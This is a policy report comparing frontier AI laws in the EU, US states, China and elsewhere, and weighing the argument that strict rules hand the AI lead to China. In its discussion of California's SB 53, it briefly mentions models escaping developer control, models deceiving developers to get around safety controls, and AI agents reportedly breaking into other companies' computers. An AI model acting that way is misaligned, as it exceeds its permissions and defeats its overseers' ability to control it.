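# Weak AI regulation and who builds the most powerful AI systems

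## What the question is and who builds frontier AI today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the few companies able to build them. Several countries have passed or considered laws that put duties on these companies, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A common objection is that a country gains nothing by acting alone, because if it regulates its frontier developers, developers in a less regulated country will build the most powerful systems instead.

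In American politics, that other country is nearly always China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", made the argument on television in June 2026, a week after President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for AI companies. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he warns against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. With such an agency, he says, "I think we could lose this AI race to China", because the American lead is only six to nine months. Some people who want AI development to slow down accept part of this. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, since Chinese projects would pull ahead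 after that.

In this dispute, weak regulation means that developers of frontier models have few binding and enforced legal duties. A country can have weak regulation in this sense and still be strict in other ways. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, writes that the Chinese state has cowed its technology entrepreneurs since 2020 and restricts their use of foreign chips. Neither policy requires anyone to make a frontier model safe. The American framework of June 2026 is voluntary, but American law bans selling the best AI chips to China.

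### Relocation and overtaking

A less regulated country could gain the lead in two ways. Developers might move there to escape the rules at home (relocation), or developers already there might pass foreign rivals slowed by regulation (overtaking).

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes a small case of relocation. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of chips from Nvidia, the dominant American designer. They carried their training data in suitcases, 15 hard drives to a case, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train their model in Malaysia and fly home with it. They were avoiding American limits on chip sales, not safety rules, and their company did not move. Taking a training run abroad is a much smaller step than moving the head office of OpenAI or Anthropic.

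The closest recent case of overtaking is Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, ranked it first on a test of automating office software and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long office assignments. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned within hours of the launch that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 would do real work. Moonshot had been in China all along, so no developer had relocated, and it came close to the front without passing it. Late in 2026, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's overall index against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

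Relocation and overtaking are separate routes, so evidence about one doesn't settle the other, though people often use it that way. Relocation depends on whether the law follows a company abroad, what a move would cost, and whether the new host has the chips and power. Overtaking depends on how many months the rules delay the leader, how big its lead was, and whether the follower can keep its speed once the leader slows. China could overtake a strict country even if no developer ever left, and a strict country could lose its best developer to a third country with looser rules even if China were five years behind.

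The remedies also differ. A law that covers every model sold in a large market removes much of the reason to relocate, but it doesn't slow a rival that doesn't sell there. The current US debate is mostly about rivals overtaking American developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the "common intuition" that China would keep advancing at about the same rate if the United States slowed, and disputes it, arguing that Chinese developers draw heavily on American ones. Even if ChinaTalk is right, that doesn't settle whether an American developer would relocate.

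### Head office, data centers and customers

The country that "has" frontier AI can mean the country where a company has its head office, the one where its data centers are, or any country where it sells. These are often different countries. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours. OpenAI serves around a billion users worldwide, and many Americans use Chinese models.

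A government can base a rule on any of the three, so a company that moves its head office may still be bound by rules it hoped to escape.

The distinction also affects the statistics. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts each system under the country of the main organization behind it. Epoch AI counts clusters of AI chips under the country where they are located. On that measure, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. If a Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia, Our World in Data would count the model under China, while Epoch AI would count the chips under Malaysia.

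### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier developer needs compute, capital, researchers, data and electricity. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run models. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, seventeen times as many as two years before. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which ranked fifth among the developers Epoch measured, used about 615,000. Epoch's middle estimates for the top five add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, so these five American companies use roughly a third of all AI compute.

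Governments can restrict compute because so few companies make it. Export controls are laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries or users. The American and Dutch governments have used them since 2019 to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and in December 2024 the United States added the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese companies have partly got round the controls through remote access, renting chips that stay in data centers abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened the rules on that too.

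Compute also accounts for most of what AI developers spend. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Compute made up 57% to 70% of total spending in 2025 at Anthropic and at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch figures reproduced in Awesome Capital (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest developers are planning infrastructure that will cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits.

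The cost of training one model is a poor guide to the cost of competing at the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed that the model that startled the stock market in January 2025 cost just $6 million to train. But developers also have to pay for experiments and for the chips that serve their customers. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Revenue helps cover these costs, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

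China has the other inputs. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree there, although its AI companies are small. Qian estimates that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. China is far ahead in electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. OpenAI's entire fleet of chips drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Cheap power helps a company run less efficient chips but can't replace chips it doesn't have, so Qian argues that advanced chips and memory are what limit China now.

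The kind of data developers need has changed. They first train a model on text from the internet, where American and Chinese companies draw on largely the same pool (only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese). A growing share of the work comes afterwards, in post-training, which needs specialised data such as worked problems and practice tasks. Qian cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

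Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which gives it part of the stronger model's ability for a fraction of the effort. Anthropic says that Alibaba, a Chinese technology giant, exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's Claude models in three months. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

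### The leading developers by country

The most widely used measure for comparing developers is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how steeply scores on it rise with ability, so that success on hard benchmarks counts for more. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 14 points is about a year of progress. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that those who release their models openly do so more, which would make Chinese models look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

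By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI data that run to December 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. In November 2026 the top two models on the index were still American, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Individual companies hold the lead only briefly. GPT-4 kept it for about a year from March 2023, and by Epoch AI's count the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

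| Home country | Leading developers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, 65, in late 2026 (Tom's Hardware) |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, as a subsidiary of Google | Its Gemini 2.5 Pro set an ECI record in March 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| China | Moonshot AI, Zhipu (Z.ai), DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Tencent | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2026 (Tom's Hardware) |
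| France | Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3 had an ECI of 135 in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had 147 (Epoch AI) |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-40B had an ECI of 102 in 2023, when GPT-4 had 126 (Epoch AI) |

The table lists Google DeepMind twice because Epoch's data assign it to both the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in London and still has its head office there, but Google owns it and supplies its chips. The finding that every frontier model is American therefore depends on counting Gemini as American. For the question of regulation, listing the company under both countries is probably more accurate, since both governments have some power over it.

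The 18-point gap between the American and Chinese entries should be read with caution, because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests shortly before and the new ones set Chinese models back slightly. China's strength is its number of developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Most of these Chinese developers publish their best models with open weights, meaning they release the trained parameters and anyone with enough compute can run and alter the model. The leading American developers keep theirs closed. Nobody can recall open weights after release, so a country may end up using powerful models that none of its own companies built and that its rules for developers did not cover.

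Few leading AI models come from outside the United States and China. South Korea produced five of the leading models of 2025, against 50 from the United States and 30 from China, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a second-hand summary of Stanford's report. Making that list is much easier than reaching the top of the ECI. In a chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute in August 2026, and Canada, Japan and India are grouped under "all other countries". The chart is rough because Epoch has no compute figure for some of the largest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. For now, then, the question of overtaking concerns only China. Relocation could involve many more countries, because a host needs chips, power and a welcoming government, but not a frontier developer of its own.

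## How strictly countries regulate frontier AI developers

Which countries have looser rules for frontier developers depends on the kind of rule. The table compares countries on five questions: whether frontier developers have a binding legal duty, what triggers it, what they must do before and after release, who enforces it, and how large the penalty can be. Three American states have their own rows because the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

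Several of the laws apply only to models trained using more than a certain number of calculations. The usual American threshold is 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| Jurisdiction | Binding duty? | Trigger | Before and after release | Enforcer | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, since August 2025 | Any general-purpose model; safety duties normally start at 10^25 operations | Document and test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
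| United States (federal) | No | None | Voluntary review before release; voluntary controls and audits | Nobody | None |
| California | Yes, since January 2026 | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
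| New York | Yes, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general and a new office for AI | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois | Yes, from January 2027 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | State attorney general | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| China | Yes, mainly on content | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and register; then filter and label output | Cyberspace Administration of China | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for banned content; suspension of the service |
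| South Korea | Yes, since January 2026 | 10^26 operations for the safety duties | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | Only a general duty to cooperate with the government | Developing or using AI | Nothing specific | Government can investigate and advise | None |
| United Kingdom, India, Singapore, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | None specific to frontier models | None | Voluntary guidance or testing | Nobody, for frontier safety | None, for frontier safety |

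### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts the broadest duties on frontier developers. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of these requirements.

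The safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can find out about a model that is still in training. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

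The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which a group of independent experts finished in July 2025. Developers who sign agree to define in advance which risks they would accept, to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model, and to report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

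For the first year, the Commission could not penalize developers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, ask for access to source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines, and a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

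### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall only on large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

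A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that occurs because the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, since a model can do harm before any customer has access to it.

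California's SB 53 sets no safety standard. Each developer decides what to promise, and the state can fine it for breaking those promises. A developer could lower its risk of a fine by promising very little, but the public would be able to read what it had promised.

The rules on reporting incidents are also narrower than they look. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls also counts if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer might not have to report that its AI agent broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed break-ins by their agents, according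 to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The law's largest fine is $1 million per violation. Epoch AI's cost estimate implies that Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Such a fine can't deter a frontier developer by itself, so the law relies mainly on publicity and on employees who report problems. It bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

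New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same thresholds as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register and, if they are privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements without a new vote in the legislature. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

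Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the first American law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. From 2028, the auditor will have access to unredacted documents and report on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it departed from its framework, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. As in California, the developer writes the framework, so an audit could find that a developer followed its framework even if the framework was inadequate.

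In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register, and that auditors can also apply for a higher, state-approved status. Developers have a legal incentive to get an audit, because a court can consider it if someone sues over harm from a model, although the audit doesn't settle the case. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered officials to recommend by November 16 whether auditors should work inside frontier companies, whether the state should verify a "kill switch" for frontier models, and whether developers should have to report every loss of control.

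These laws have had support from both parties. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a similar law with the same compute threshold. A House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to it. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back.

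### Federal policy

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had put requirements on developers. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order that lets developers submit their most advanced models for government review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* says this brings policy full circle, but the new review is voluntary.

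The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary too. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promise "four layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

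The accord's third layer is close to what Illinois will require from 2028. A company that drops its outside auditor would break the law in Illinois, but under the accord it would only break a promise to the president and its competitors. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the promises into law.

Meanwhile the administration has tried to stop states from passing their own rules. Congress can override state law by passing a statute (preemption), but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating some state laws as already preempted. Neither the order nor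 the proposal is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. As of July, the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The elections of November 2026 made a federal ban on state AI rules less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, began in July as a bipartisan proposal that would have stopped states from adding rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on November 19 the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version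 that would set minimum federal rules and let states keep stricter ones. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

The FRONTIER Act would move the United States from the bottom of the table to near the top. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A more radical bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. But Trump can veto either bill, and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

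### China

China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public, and its rules mostly concern content. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies put into force in August 2023. The Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can therefore train a model of any size and use it in its own laboratory without registering it under these rules. California, by contrast, requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

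If a chatbot could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company behind it must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before opening it to the public. In practice, this covers all the well-known chatbots. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document in February 2024 that explains what the assessment involves, and a national standard has since built on it. The document lists 31 risks. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes content that incites people to overthrow the state. Others concern discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

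The company must first check its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions and gives the model a random sample of 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs two more lists of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on the first list and no more than 5% of those on the second. The second list includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by having its model decline to discuss politics. The company submits its results to the authorities, who can test the model themselves before they accept the registration.

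The duties continue after release. If a chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have had to visibly label AI-generated content that could mislead people, and to mark the files with hidden data. Rules on services that imitate a human personality, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required these services to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and hand the conversation to a person if a user threatened suicide.

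The Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. Under the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, a company that fails to deal with banned content can be fined up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases. The authorities can also suspend its service or revoke its licence, which would hurt a company with one main product far more than the fine. Fines for violating privacy law can reach 5% of turnover.

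Very little of this concerns catastrophic risk. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the standards committee and other bodies released in September 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI and the use of AI to help make biological and nuclear weapons, but it is only guidance. The amended Cybersecurity Law mentions monitoring AI risks as a task for the state but gives developers no specific duty to do so. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, which have about the same legal force as the White House accord. None of these texts requires developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and to report the result, whereas developers in Europe must test for and report serious risks of that kind.

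The Chinese state probably has more power over AI developers than its written rules give it. Wang describes how officials intimidated the country's best-known technology entrepreneurs, and officials who could do that would hardly need a frontier AI law to stop a project that alarmed them. But developers can't plan around this power, and outsiders can't check whether officials use it for safety.

### Other countries

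South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the only other national law in the table with specific safety duties for very large models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system to monitor incidents. These requirements put Korea in the same group as Europe, but the maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, is too small to matter much to a large foreign developer. The government has also promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

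Japan's 2025 AI law encourages companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it sets no fines.

The British government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but no law has followed. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has considerable expertise, but developers can refuse to take part.

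India's November 2025 guidelines recommend relying on existing law. India is stricter about content and has required labels on realistic synthetic media since February 2026. Singapore publishes detailed voluntary frameworks and testing tools. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have ethics principles and national strategies, but neither has a binding law on frontier safety. In 2025 Saudi Arabia also published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centers on Saudi soil under foreign law. A developer in one of those centers could remain subject to another country's rules.

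### Why a single scale from weak to strict misleads

China regulates AI content far more strictly than the United States does. Chinese developers can't release a chatbot that criticises the government, which American developers can do without permission. Europe has the strictest rules on catastrophic risk, followed by California, while China has almost no binding ones. The United States is probably the strictest on exports, because it bans the sale of the best AI chips to China.

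The Chinese security assessment is also the nearest thing in the table to a licence. Neither Europe nor any of the three American states has the "FDA for AI" that Sacks warned about. Developers there can release a model without official approval, although the European Commission can order it off the market afterwards. China makes companies wait for approval, to keep political control, and still has the second-strongest group of developers in the world.

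Published country rankings and counts of laws are poor measures of how strictly countries regulate frontier developers. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) covers 138 countries. Researchers in each one collected evidence on government frameworks, government actions and the work of other organisations, across subjects such as labour rights and gender equality. The index measures a country's commitment to responsible AI in general, so a country can score well without putting any duty on frontier developers. The technology trade group CCIA found that American states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast, but that count gives SB 53 the same weight as a law on any other AI subject.

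Only the European Union clearly has both binding duties on catastrophic risk and penalties large enough to matter to a frontier developer. Comparing jurisdictions on these two points alone is probably most useful for the question of who builds the most powerful AI systems.

### Strictness and the location of developers

Weak regulation does not seem to have attracted frontier developers to the countries at the bottom of the table. Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have no binding frontier rules, and none of them has a developer near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Britain has Google DeepMind, but the company started there long before anyone proposed such rules. The leading American developers are concentrated in California, the first state to regulate them.

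Europe has the strictest law, the AI Act, and only one developer of note, Mistral, which was well behind the leaders when Epoch AI compared them in May 2025. The Act can't have caused this gap, because Europe was already behind before the Act existed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than a year before the Act became law and more than two years before its duties on general-purpose models applied. The Act could still make the gap harder to close.

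Having frontier developers may also lead a place to regulate them, because governments regulate the industries they have. SB 53 opens with the finding that "California is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". A legislature in a state without frontier developers has less reason to write such a law and fewer companies to apply it to. If more places with developers pass frontier laws, strict rules will be correlated with strong developers even if the rules do nothing to help those developers.

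The comparison is also weak because only two countries have developers at or near the frontier. Those countries also differ in chips, capital, size and political system, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of regulation. Nearly all the laws are also too new to have affected where anyone built a company. By early December 2026, California's law had been in force for eleven months and the Commission had had the power to impose fines for four, while New York's and Illinois' laws had not yet taken effect. The pattern does show that light rules alone are not enough to bring frontier developers to a country. It can't show whether much stricter rules in the United States would drive developers away or slow them enough for China to catch up.

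## The view that strict rules hand the lead to less regulated countries

Many American politicians and AI executives expect strict rules to let less regulated countries take the lead in AI. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, traces the argument to fights over privacy and antitrust law that predate frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, told Congress that American companies had to be able to innovate in areas like facial recognition or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, later applied the same reasoning to AI: "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

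### The argument in its supporters' words

David Sacks has made this argument repeatedly. After estimating in June 2026 that America led by six to nine months, he told Fox Business that "every month counts" and that Americans might "hand this incredible technology to China" by overreacting. In July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He wrote, "The rest of the world won't play by our rules if we bog ..." according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

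Kimi K3 is good evidence that Chinese developers are close, but it does little to show that regulation let them get close. The United States had no federal law on frontier models at the time, and California's had been in force for about six months. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. Sacks could answer that he is warning about rules Washington might adopt next. But his own estimate of the lead has grown since June 2025, when he said China was three to six months behind, as Alexandra Alper reported for Reuters. Both estimates are rough, and he gave the same advice with each.

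President Trump has made the argument official policy. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and proposes withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump said American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026 he again refused to put "brakes" on AI, and the voluntary accord he signed that month fits this position.

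Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted Congress to block state AI laws, said that America would beat China if it could "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

OpenAI (2025) made a more specific argument in a March submission to the White House. It wrote that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" when American states pass their own AI laws, because these laws "are easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies". The term usually means that a company moves or restructures to escape a rule. In OpenAI's argument, Chinese developers gain without moving, while their American competitors comply. Abiri describes the same passage as a warning that AI development will go to countries with little oversight, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

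### The premises and the three versions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Strict rules cost developers time or money.
2. Rivals in less regulated countries are close behind, or developers can easily move to those countries.
3. Even a small lead matters greatly.
4. So a country that regulates strictly will lose the lead, and will lose more by this than the rules could gain.

A country could lose the lead whether or not small leads matter. But supporters of this view can show that the loss would outweigh the benefits of regulation only if small leads do matter.

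A third version of the argument, besides relocation and overtaking, is that strict rules discourage people from founding new AI companies. Each version depends on different assumptions.

| Version | How costly the rules must be | What else must be true | What needn't be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | More costly than moving | The rules don't follow the developer, and the new host has enough chips and power | A foreign rival is close behind |
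| Overtaking | Enough delay to use up the lead | The rival keeps its pace when the leader slows | Any developer can move |
| Companies never founded | Enough to put off founders or investors | New companies could otherwise have reached the frontier | Established developers can move, or a rival is close behind |

OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies decide where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance" (quoted in Abiri). In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), the company adds that investment will flow to countries whose rules encourage AI development and that talent will gather where the training happens. The UK government had already complained that leading developers train their models in places with clearer or more permissive rules. The think tank Onward names the United States, Japan and Singapore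 as examples.

All of these statements are about copyright. Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so a developer can train its model outside Britain to avoid British copyright law and still sell the model there. Training abroad doesn't avoid the EU's AI Act, which covers models sold in Europe wherever they were trained. The British case shows that developers will choose a country with looser rules when doing so is easy, but it is weak evidence of whether they would leave over a safety law.

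In a July 2025 essay, Human Progress, a free-market website, recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. A ship flies a flag of convenience when its owner registers it in a foreign country with lower taxes and looser rules. The American register held half of the world's shipping capacity in the 1950s and holds 0.57% now. Human Progress suggests that AI could move abroad in the same way if the United States starts licensing it.

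But a shipowner can change registers and keep using the same ship and ports, while a frontier developer that moved its operations would need chips, power and staff in the new country. Estonia is also an odd choice because it belongs to the EU, where the AI Act applies. Sacks doesn't seem worried about small havens. In June 2025, according to MeriTalk, he said that no country except China could really compete with the United States in talent, chips, power and the other things AI needs.

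In the version of this view that Sacks has in mind, strict rules let another country overtake the leader. Whether that happens depends on whether the delays accumulate. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and introduces a two-month government review before each release. If developers can work on their next model during the review, every American model comes out two months late and the lead settles at six months. If they have to stop and wait each time, the delays add up, and the lead is gone after four models. A lead of six to nine months is short, but a single month's delay wouldn't end it, so "every month counts" is only true if a slightly smaller lead is worth much less than a slightly larger one.

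Supporters of this view have several reasons to think a lead might matter. The leader's customers may build its model into their products and find it hard to switch. Philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Abiri discusses, expects the advantage to compound through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. A developer a few months ahead when that process accelerated might never be caught. Others want democracies to build the most powerful systems first so that authoritarian governments can't set the terms for everyone else.

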